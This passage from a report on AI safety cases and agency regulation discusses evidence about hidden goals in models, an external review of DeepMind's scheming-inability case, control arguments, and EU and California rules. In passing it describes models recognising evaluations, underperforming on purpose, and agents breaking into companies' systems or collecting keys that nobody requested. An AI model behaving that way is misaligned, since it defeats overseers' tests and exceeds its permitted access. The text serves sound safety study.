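| The model never recognises the tests | 0.08 | 2% |
| It may recognise the behavioural tests | 0.24 | 6% |
| Recognising them also spoils the inspection | 0.44 | 10% |

The reviewer has the same three clean reports in every row, so she can't tell from their agreement which row she is in. The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who began with a 50% chance that the claim was false would end at about 7% in the top row and 31% in the bottom one.

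Test recognition is only one possible shared cause of error. If the same engineers wrote the specification, the test questions and the hypotheses for the inspection, all three will miss any goal the engineers didn't think of. If one AI model both graded the tests and ran the inspection, the two results will tend to miss the same things. And if the live service runs a different version from the one the company examined, none of the reports describe the version in use.

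The company can make the sources of evidence more independent by choosing methods that would fail for different reasons. The inspectors could record the system's internal activity while it answers ordinary customers' questions, and an outside group could draw up the list of goals to look for. These changes will often strengthen the safety case more than adding test questions would.

The multiplication is also unreliable when the results disagree. A successful causal intervention is a counterexample to the company's claim, so the reviewer should not average it with two clean reports. The company has to explain the counterexample or withdraw the claim.

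### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. They argued that the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not cause severe harm even if it had such aims, so the case did not depend on showing that it had none. To cause such harm, the model would need both the stealth of a very skilled human and basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it. It did poorly on tests of these abilities.

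Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months trying to break this argument. They praised DeepMind's openness in setting it out, but found that the tests supported it less than their number suggested. Nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on one situation, in which the model has to realise it can't finish a task without editing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests in total. Of the five stealth tests, they thought two gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim and two gave weak evidence against it.

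They concluded that the results gave moderate support to a narrow claim, that the model does not reliably show these behaviours on these tests. The results gave weak support to the claim that mattered, that the model lacks the abilities it would need in deployment. They declined to publish likelihood ratios because such estimates are highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two team members who weighed the evidence found that the exercise forced them to examine it carefully, but that its output was not directly useful. The invented numbers above are similarly best used to find out which assumption changes the answer most.

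Another problem was that DeepMind's paper did not specify whether its claim covered the model alone or the model with its tools and memory. Barrett and colleagues wrote their own description of a realistic deployment, with eleven components, and noted that the tests covered only one of them, the language model. A prompt or a memory store could supply the awareness that the model had not shown on its own.

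The reviewers also challenged the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which DeepMind inferred that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. They cited two cases that involved no stealth. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after deploying bad code. Both were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. The cases show that ordinary oversight can let a very damaging change through, but not how often a scheming model could exploit this.

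Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standards of a deployment decision, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it for one. Some of the gaps would be unremarkable in a research paper, but they matter a great deal to anyone who wants to reuse the argument in a real safety case. Changing the claim from inability to non-agency would not remove them, because the new claim would depend just as heavily on behavioural tests.

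### What safety engineers object to

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare safety cases for frontier AI with long-standing practice in fields such as aerospace. They mainly criticise AI developers for building a system, testing it, and then writing a justification for releasing it. They argue that an aerospace system is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the safety argument. A developer who starts writing the safety case after training can report only that it found no problems.

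They also object to evidence presented without an argument. In a published template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills, they found the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks resting directly on evidence, with no explanation of why the evidence supports it. The forecasting company would make the same mistake if it put only "300 clean pairs" under "the model's answers do not favour a lasting outcome". It also needs to explain why those questions would have revealed such a goal if the model had one.

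Safety engineers begin with hazards, the possible sources of harm. Feakins and colleagues find that AI safety cases treat hazards inconsistently. They ask, for example, whether a wrongly specified goal counts as a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage. The forecasting product would cause harm if a misleading forecast led an insurer to leave a ship without cover or wrongly cancel a policy. Pursuing a goal is not itself a harm. An engineer who started with the harm would list a hidden goal as one cause and plain error as another, which may well be more common.

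The aerospace comparison has limits, because early design decisions determine less about a trained network than about an engine. Feakins and colleagues' worked example covers two hazards and takes its evidence from existing research. It shows how to lay out a better safety case, but does not show that any particular system is safe.

The method itself is also open to doubt. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, favour safety cases but acknowledge critics who point to the lack of robust evidence that they work as a form of regulation. They say that industries have adopted safety cases because they look sensible, and warn that a safety case can turn into a paper exercise, a danger highlighted by the review of the 2006 loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A tidy argument tree does not prevent this if the company wrote it to defend a decision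 it had already made.

Lee and colleagues analysed 112 studies on safety cases and structured safety arguments and found related weaknesses. Claims that a system is "no worse" than another often lacked a numerical threshold. Many cases did not state how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was. At most a tenth of the studies linked claims to monitoring after release.

Their templates require the developer to fill these gaps. In their worked example, an AI model replaces one of two people who score bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, the inconsistency between the AI and a human reviewer was 2.8%, compared with 3.0% between two humans. The limit, set in advance, was 5%. Such a trial can still mislead, for instance if synthetic bids are easier to score than real ones, but a reader can see which result would have counted as a failure. The forecasting company could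 do the same by stating in advance the largest shift in probability it will tolerate between paired questions.

### Arguing from inability or restricted access

A developer can sometimes avoid the question of whether its system has goals by arguing that the system is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* sets out how to do this, using hacking as its example. The developer divides the risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a route to harm and a target, and concentrates on the easiest ones, since a system that can't manage those is very unlikely to manage harder ones. It then chooses test tasks to represent each scenario, runs the evaluations, and explains why they would have revealed the ability, including what it did to detect a model that was underperforming on purpose.

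The forecasting company could use this template to argue that its model can't copy itself to another server, but not that the model can't shade a forecast, because a model that can state a probability of 60% can also state 65%. Inability arguments don't work for abilities that the product needs. They also weaken over time when developers are trying to improve the relevant abilities. Barrett and colleagues' review makes this point about situational awareness, which helps a model do useful work.

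The AI Security Institute expects confidence in an inability argument to fall as test results approach the danger threshold, because small errors in the tests or in the threshold then matter more. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) think such arguments are probably no longer viable for the most capable systems.

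They reached this view while working through an invented example. RobotCorp makes robots that share a workspace with people, and it wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of the software. The team tried to reuse DeepMind's safety case as a ready-made component, the way a railway engineer might reuse the safety case for a signal. It didn't fit because it concerned harms that the reviewers had put at over $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. It also relied on oversight inside Google, which RobotCorp would not receive with the model.

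The team therefore rested most of the argument on restrictions and defences around the agent, such as monitoring the code it writes, designing the robots to withstand bad code, and being able to shut down affected systems. They listed 18 defeaters, with the status and severity of each. One was that a model might recognise an evaluation and adjust its behaviour. Barrett and colleagues rated this as severe for the argument from inability and as inapplicable to the arguments from control. Restricting access avoids the problem because a model without a password can't use one, whether or not it suspects a test.

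However, controls had serious defeaters of their own. The agent might act faster than its overseers could respond, and a single fault might disable several defences at once. The team could not complete the case for deployment, so they changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in better controls and more evidence.

### When the agency claim is worth making

If a company can block the harmful action without making the product useless, it can leave the system's goals out of the safety argument. Nobody needs to know whether the forecasting model has the goal of cancelling policies if it has no connection to the system that cancels them. The auditor can check the connection in an afternoon, whereas she might spend months investigating the model's goals without finding an answer.

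Restricting access does not help when the harm would come through the model's normal output, as with a slanted forecast. Even then, the company may do better to make a claim about the harm itself. It could compare past forecasts with events and show that about 70% of the ports given a 70% chance of reopening did reopen, and that this held equally for customers close to renewing their contracts. This comparison would reveal a large, frequent slant, whether or not the model's goals caused it.

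But such a record covers only the sorts of questions that customers have already asked. It provides little evidence about how the model would behave in a rare crisis, when one forecast could decide whether a customer stays. A well-supported claim that the model does not aim to keep customers would cover that case, because it concerns the reason for the model's behaviour. It would also cover ways of keeping customers that nobody had thought to list.

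The claim is also useful in cases that rest mainly on controls. The AI Security Institute points out that a developer who argues from safeguards against misuse must still show that the system is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally. Once a model is that capable, the developer needs another reason to believe it won't do so, which evidence about its goals could provide. Engineers also design a defence differently if they expect the system to search for a way around it than if they expect only occasional mistakes.

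Finally, a property of the model itself would be present in every copy. RobotCorp could not buy Google's overseers, but if the model's weights contained no harmful goals, the same would be true of RobotCorp's copy. Barrett and colleagues say that customers would benefit from a case showing that a model is harmless in any deployment because its aims are sound, but they know of no such case. LawZero hopes to support a comparable case with Scientist AI, though not for agents that customers build on top of it.

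These are reasons to keep collecting evidence about goals, even though arguments based on it are the hardest of the three kinds to check. The forecasting company would be unwise to rely on this evidence alone where serious harm is possible, but could safely use it to decide how much more protection to add. For example, if the chance of a hidden goal might be 10% rather than 2%, a second forecaster should check any answer on which a large policy depends.

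### Changes that void the classification

Any conclusion the company reaches about version 3 applies only to a particular combination of weights, scaffold, permissions and use. Some changes to that combination affect only one branch of the argument, while others invalidate almost all of it.

| Change | What it undermines | What someone has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool, such as email | The claim that nothing passes between sessions, and tests run without the tool | The check of permissions, and behavioural tests with the tool available |
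| Memory that lasts between sessions | The same claim, which is now false | The main argument, with tests over long series of sessions |
| Fine-tuning, meaning further training of the finished model | The training records, the behavioural tests and the inspection | All three, though the audit of the scaffold still holds |
| A customer's own scaffold | The stated use, and possibly the separation between sessions | A new case for the combined system, which the customer may have to write |

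Even a small change can make the classification lapse. Engineers might add a memory file only so that the product remembers which port a customer usually asks about, but the model could write other things in it. The company might restore the classification by limiting the file to a port name chosen from a fixed list, a limit that an auditor can verify.

A safety case therefore needs an expiry rule that doesn't depend on someone noticing a change. DeepMind's case was meant to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months, but Barrett and colleagues criticise this limit in their review because it isn't tied to anything measurable. They recommend that developers specify which events trigger a reassessment, how they will update the case with data from real use, and the exact conditions under which the case stops being valid.

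The RobotCorp team chose a stricter arrangement. Their claim expires after three months, and any change of model, even from Gemini 2.5 to a hypothetical 2.6, suspends the agent's right to merge code until someone revalidates it. The forecasting company could enforce a similar rule in software. At start-up, the service would compare digital fingerprints of the weights, scaffold and permissions with those recorded in the safety case. If they didn't match, or the case had expired, the service would run without the search tool.

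The company need not start again after every update. Lee and colleagues describe a pattern for systems that change continually. After each update, the developer shows that it followed its change procedure, that the new version does not do significantly worse than the old one on safety tests, and that measurements from live use remain within preset limits. For the forecasting product, one such measurement could be the weekly gap in accuracy between customers who are about to renew and everyone else.

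Comparing each version only with the one before it can hide a gradual decline. If the company tolerates a shift of half a percentage point per update, ten updates could add up to five points without any of them failing. The company should therefore also compare every new version with the first one that passed. It will also need to replace the tests, since the old questions may be in later models' training data.

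Customers' scaffolds are harder to manage, because the company may never see them. In other industries, the maker of a component states the conditions under which its safety claim holds and the installer's duties. Barrett and colleagues' study of RobotCorp recommends that AI developers do the same. The forecasting company's conditions might be that a person reads each answer before anyone acts on it, that no software feeds earlier answers back into the model, and that the customer reports any new connection. An insurer that wants to cancel policies automatically would then know that the company's safety case does not cover that use. The insurer could repeat the behavioural tests on its own setup, but would need the company's help to repeat the inspection.

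## Writing an agency test into law

The forecasting company's contracts can set conditions only for its own customers. A legislature that wants every agent on the market to keep logs or have an off switch, for example, must define which products count as agents.

### The drafter's choices

Whoever drafts the law has to make five choices, and every option invites some kind of error.

| Choice | One option and its likely error | Another option and its likely error |
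|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | The maker's intention: a company can escape by relabelling its product | Capability or behaviour: harmless software that retries a failed task may count |
| Who classifies the system | The developer: it has a reason to pick the lighter category | The regulator: decisions come late because it has too few staff |
| Who has the burden of proof | The developer: harmless products count as agents when evidence is unclear | The regulator: agents escape when evidence is unclear |
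| What evidence counts | One official test: developers design their products to pass it | Anything relevant: developers can't predict the decision |
| What the regulator can see | Published material: a careless developer looks much like a discreet one | Weights, logs and staff: secrets may leak, and few officials can interpret what they see |

How much a classification error matters depends on what the regulator does with the result. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 products on a market are agents, and a regulator's test identifies 80% of the agents but wrongly flags 10% of the other products. It will flag 80 agents and 90 non-agents, and miss 20 agents. If developers of flagged products only have to send in a list of tool permissions, the 90 false alarms do little harm, and the regulator could lower the test's threshold to catch more of the 20 missed agents. If the regulator bans flagged products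 from the market, more than half of the bans will be mistakes.

A drafter can also divide the burden of proof by requiring the developer, which has the records, to produce them and the regulator to show what they prove. The developer then couldn't win by withholding its logs, and the regulator would have to do more than point out that some doubt remains.

### How California defines a driverless vehicle

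California has had to make these choices for cars. Its 2012 law on autonomous vehicles covers technology capable of driving without a person's control or monitoring. Tesla could therefore argue that the law did not apply to Full Self-Driving because the software could not yet do this, while critics pointed to Tesla's plans for it to do so.

The rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026 cover both. Under its *Order to Adopt*, an autonomous vehicle is "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Levels 3, 4 or 5 of the SAE standard. To decide whether a vehicle qualifies, the DMV may rely on "any relevant information" available to it, such as the manufacturer's demonstrations, reports from other regulators, and media sources.

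The California DMV published its draft in April 2025 and took comments until June. It then revised the text twice, taking further comments in December 2025 and in January and February 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department amended the definition to clarify what kinds of information it might use, and lists the three examples. The department stated that relevant information is not limited to these examples, so they don't narrow the clause.

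Because of the "or", a company's stated aim can bring a vehicle under the rules but can't keep it out. A prototype that needs constant help from its driver is covered if the company is trying to build a car that drives itself. A car that can already drive itself is covered even if the manufacturer sells it as driver assistance.

The rules also state that having a person monitor the vehicle does not affect whether it counts as an autonomous test vehicle. This fills the gap Smith had noticed in the edition of the SAE standard that California cited in 2021.

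The open list of evidence lets the department use material that the manufacturer doesn't control. It can weigh a promotional video or a federal crash report against a letter from the company's lawyers. A company also gains less from rewriting its website if newspapers have already quoted the old version.

### What the wording costs in certainty

The definition does not explain when a vehicle is "designed with the goal" of driving itself, so it is unclear whether a supervised feature and its driverless successor count as the same design. If a manufacturer sells a Level 2 feature and tells investors that it hopes to offer driverless cars in five years, it can't be sure whether the rules cover the cars it sells now.

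The first sentence of the definition adds to the problem because it describes an autonomous vehicle as one that has an automated driving system and "is capable of operating" without a person's active control or monitoring. A manufacturer could argue that its vehicle must fit this description before the "or" applies, and that the department can't widen the 2012 law by regulation. The department could reply that the rules define the driving system itself as hardware and software that are capable of the whole driving task or designed for it, and a court might have to decide.

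The evidence clause creates a different uncertainty. Media sources include careful road tests and rumours, and the clause doesn't rank them or specify how much evidence is enough. Since the department "may" rely on such information, it could also act against one manufacturer based on a newspaper report and ignore a similar report about another. A drafter could reduce this risk by requiring the regulator to let the manufacturer respond before deciding, and to publish its reasons.

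The new wording gives the DMV a stronger argument if it wants to challenge the Level 2 classification of Tesla's feature, but the DMV still has to make that decision.

### What the safety case must contain

A manufacturer whose vehicle falls under the rules needs a permit and must describe its safety case in its permit application. The safety case must show that safety engineering has ensured the driving system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. The description must cover the evidence on functional safety (what happens when a part fails), safety of the intended function (whether the system is safe when nothing has failed), AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety.

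It must also address a list of core elements, which include:

- how the manufacturer will use the vehicles, and the likely hazards of that use
- the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive itself
- how the parts of the system interact, and how the manufacturer fitted them to the vehicle
- the testing process, including how the manufacturer deals with failed tests
- how the vehicle communicates with people
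- how the manufacturer manages safety risks, with examples of incidents it detected and what it did about them
- how remote staff help the vehicle, including the average and maximum delays in communication
- how the manufacturer responds to incidents and investigates them

The elements on driving conditions and remote staff apply only to driverless testing and deployment.

The department asks manufacturers to describe how the evidence supports the argument, rather than submit all the evidence, which it notes may be "highly technical and voluminous". This saves its staff a lot of reading, but they first see the evidence in the manufacturer's summary. The department also removed "completed" from its definition of a safety case, because manufacturers have to keep refining the document. No single standard covers all of automated driving, so the department does not prescribe one, and each manufacturer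 has to explain which standards and methods it used.

Manufacturers also have to test on the road for at least 50,000 miles with light vehicles and 500,000 with heavy ones, first with a safety driver and then without one, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a serious crash can only rule out a rate above about one in 17,000 miles. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so the test mileage is almost no evidence of whether the vehicle is less deadly than a human driver, and most of that assurance has to come from the safety case.

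The DMV can limit how many vehicles a manufacturer runs, and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. It therefore doesn't have to choose between full permission and a ban, so a decision that is too lenient or too strict does less harm.

A manufacturer that persuades the department that its car is only Level 2 avoids these duties, which gives it an incentive to claim the lower level. A law on AI agents could weaken this kind of incentive by requiring developers who claim an exemption to submit a short argument for it, with evidence. The forecasting company would then have to explain why its search loop doesn't make the product an agent.

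### The EU regulates AI systems, not agents

The European Union's AI Act has no legal category for agents. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is "designed to operate with ..." and that, for "explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) require little autonomy. A system that waits for a person to type a question qualifies if it generates the answer without the person controlling or exactly specifying it. The original forecasting model meets this test, and adding a search loop doesn't change that.

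The definition combines design and behavioural criteria for agency. "Designed to operate" refers to the design, but the Commission explains that implicit objectives "may be deduced from the behaviour" of a system. The Commission also distinguishes a system's objectives from its intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind, so a company couldn't disprove an implicit objective by citing the purpose stated in its brochure. This makes little practical difference, however, because almost any AI system has an objective in this broad sense.

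*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most of the Act's heavier duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are either safety-related products or systems intended for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The forecasting product is probably not high-risk, since the Act's entry on insurance concerns life and health cover for individuals, not cargo. The duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027.

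General-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, come under separate rules. These are stricter for models that pose "systemic risk", which include those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and others that the European Commission designates. According to the Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it is designated. Agency can therefore be evidence of systemic risk, even though it isn't a legal category.

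### Scholars disagree about the missing definition

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) regard the omission as a deliberate choice to keep the law neutral between technologies. If the Act had described the agents of a particular year, legislators would have needed to update it whenever developers changed how they build agents. They argue that how an agent is regulated depends on the area in which it works, what it does to the outside world, and whose rights it affects. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, while one that answers customers' questions may only have to disclose that it is an AI, even if both have the same structure.

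Nannini and colleagues therefore advise providers to begin with an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Much of this inventory consists of checkable design features. But they conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compare eleven legal and policy frameworks and find a serious gap. They think the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" misdescribes the technology, because an agent differs from other AI in its structure. An ordinary language model processes its input once and returns text, whereas an agent acts, observes the result and acts again. On their account, a very advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while an older, smaller model has a lot if someone puts it in such a loop and lets it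 change a database. A threshold based on training computation could cover the advanced model and miss the smaller one.

Osmond and Jego argue that such definitions cover systems with no distinctive risk while failing to govern the things that make an agent dangerous, such as its permissions, its system prompt and the code that runs the loop. Their criticism has practical force, because a loop is much easier to find than a goal. Testing for a loop would also classify the forecasting product sensibly, since the upgraded version has one and the original doesn't. But their own definition requires a system to pursue goals with "minimal human intervention", so a regulator would still have to decide how much intervention is minimal.

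Gardhouse and colleagues are less concerned about the definition, which they accept covers most agents. They think the Act wrongly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that responsibility can be clearly divided between companies. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost. It also offered to deliver products in person and, when told that it couldn't, tried to contact the company's security team. These failures came from a long series of actions, so checking individual outputs before release might have missed them.

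Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, add that nobody in the supply chain sees the whole system. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, and the final users, who do know that, may be unaware of the weaknesses. Reed and colleagues want the law to cover everyone who shapes the risk, including companies that adapt a model for a particular use.

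They also distinguish solution autonomy (choosing how to reach a goal) from goal autonomy, which they say only the human user has. That is doubtful, since even GPT-OSS-20B tended to collect keys that nobody had asked for. But solution autonomy would make a useful legal trigger, because a regulator can establish from the logs that the forecasting product chooses its own searches, without having to determine whether the model has goals of its own.

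A law needs a separate definition of agents only if it sets requirements for them that don't apply to other AI systems with the same use. For example, someone has to decide whether a system is an agent if only agents must have an off switch, but not if every system that makes payments must keep a log.

### What the Commission has said about agents

When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. In July, the European Commission addressed one part of the subject in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Article 50 of the Act requires providers of AI systems intended to interact directly with people to ensure that those people know they are dealing with an AI system. The guidelines state that this requirement covers agents "if they are capable of interacting"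 with people while carrying out a task.

The Commission has thus read a provision about intention as one about capability, which resembles California's approach. If a provider can't tell in advance whether its agent will deal with people, it should design the agent to identify itself wherever contact is reasonably likely. The agent also has to disclose whom it is acting for. A provider can't avoid the duty merely because a person could review the agent's messages. This rule addresses a version of what Koopman called the Level 2 Loophole.

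Under these guidelines, the upgraded forecasting product should identify itself as an AI and name the person or company it is acting for when it fills in a port authority's contact form, because somebody at the port will probably read the message. If engineers remove its ability to submit forms, the port's staff will not receive any messages from it.

The guidelines don't bind the courts, and this part of them concerns only disclosure. Beyond disclosure, the Commission says the Act's existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents" but describes its thinking as "only preliminary". Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also said agents fall "mainly" under the rules on general-purpose AI, according to MLex's *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*.

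The AI Office was still seeking advice on 16 November, when it presented agents and AI companions to members of the AI Act Advisory Forum as the two possible topics for their advice, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

### Getting access to the models

A regulator with a good definition may still lack the staff to apply it. On 2 August 2026, the EU gained powers to demand access to the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates these models has 36 staff. Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months to review one DeepMind safety case. If the whole unit did nothing else, it could do about 100 such reviews a year. Inspecting a model's internals would probably take longer than a review of this kind.

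The Act's reach is also in dispute. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an AI Office investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other companies' systems, and notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar case reported by Google, in which one of its Gemini models got into three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing credentials.

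Many of the Act's duties depend on a company placing a product on the EU market, but Google's incident happened during a test. California's rules, by contrast, cover test vehicles as soon as they use public roads. An agency rule meant to prevent incidents like these would have to cover testing too, at least when the system has internet access.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed more direct access through legislation that would put evaluators inside the leading AI labs. The legislation would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Evaluators inside a lab could examine a model before its release and see test results the company would rather not publish. They could also confirm that the version they tested is the one customers receive, which is difficult for outsiders.

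David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase usually means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large labs could afford permanent evaluators more easily than new competitors could, so there is a real risk that such a law would protect the large labs from competition. Evaluators might also become too friendly with a lab they work in every day. A legislature could reduce both risks by exempting small developers, paying the evaluators from public funds and moving them between labs. These measures would not address the objection that the leading labs should have no part in designing their own regulation.

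### Certifying a level of autonomy

A legislature could also have an independent body classify systems. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Kevin Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate in a given environment. They define five levels by the user's role, from lowest autonomy to highest: operator (who directs the agent), collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The developer would submit an argument for a particular level, much like a safety case, and the certifying body would evaluate it.

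This proposal treats autonomy as a design decision that is separate from capability. A very capable model can operate at a low level of autonomy if its scaffold has to ask a person before each action, and an auditor can verify that requirement in the code. The auditor would have more trouble verifying that the person thinks about each request before answering it, and Reed and colleagues warn that people may come to approve whatever an AI suggests.

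The forecasting product's level can also depend on what the certifier counts as a task. An insurer's employee directs the product by asking each question, which suggests a low level, but she doesn't approve any of the searches that follow, which suggests a high one. A certificate would have to specify whether it measures her control over the questions or over the searches. It would also need to lapse when the developer changes the scaffold, and it would not reveal a slanted forecast, which a model can produce at any level.

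### Four rules for one forecasting system

Suppose a legislature is considering four rules for deciding whether a product is an agent:

1. **Declaration:** a product is an agent if its developer declares that it designed the product to pursue goals over several steps.
2. **Behavioural threshold:** a product is an agent if, in an official test that blocks its first attempt, it tries at least three alternatives of its own choosing in 10% or more of trials.
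3. **Internal inspection:** a product is an agent if causal interventions show that a goal represented inside the model steers its choices.
4. **Rebuttable declaration:** the developer declares whether the product chooses and carries out series of actions without a person approving each one. The declaration stands unless the regulator disproves it with any relevant evidence.

The table applies them to the original forecasting model, which only answers questions, and to the upgraded product with its search loop. It assumes the company declares both versions to be ordinary tools.

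| Rule | Original model | Upgraded product | What the regulator would need to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Not an agent | Not an agent | That the company filed the form |
| Behavioural threshold | Not an agent | Agent, if it keeps trying often enough | The full product in many blocked searches, and that customers get the same version |
| Internal inspection | Undecided | Undecided | The weights, the internal activity and the reliability of the method |
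| Rebuttable declaration | Not an agent | Agent, once the regulator has the logs | Scaffold code, permissions, search logs and statements to customers or staff |

The first rule costs almost nothing to administer, but it misclassifies the system as soon as the engineers add the search loop. The company could even make its declaration honestly, because the engineers added the loop to get fresher forecasts.

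The behavioural threshold gives a sensible result for both versions. The regulator would need only about 30 trials to check a product that never reaches three alternatives, because if none of those trials reaches three, the rule of three puts the rate below about 10%. The company could avoid meeting the threshold by limiting the scaffold to two further attempts. If customers get the same limit, the law has at least made the product less persistent. If the limit applies only during the test, the company is cheating as Volkswagen did, and the regulator would have to compare the test with records of real use.

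Inspectors can't tell the two versions apart by looking only at the weights, because the weights are the same. They would have to examine the model while it runs inside each product, using methods whose error rates nobody knows. If the results were inconclusive, either both versions or neither would count as agents, depending on who had the burden of proof.

Under the fourth rule, the regulator could disprove the declaration for the upgraded product with a few pages of search logs, since they record the product choosing and running its searches without anyone's approval. The engineer's message about the port authority's contact form would help but wouldn't be necessary. The regulator could use whatever evidence it found, as California's DMV can, but unlike the DMV it would have a fairly precise fact to establish, which gives developers more certainty.

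The main weakness of this rule is that nobody checks a declaration until somebody suspects it is false. The law could require developers to attach a list of the system's tools, permissions and approval steps, which would give auditors specific statements to test. The regulator could then check a random sample of these lists each year and fine companies for false entries. A company that filed an accurate list could rely on its classification until it changed any of the listed items.

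The original model is not an agent under the first, second or fourth rule, yet it could still skew its forecasts to keep customers. A legislature worried about this would do better to require every company that sells forecasts to provide accurate ones, or records that let customers check them, whether or not the forecaster is an agent.
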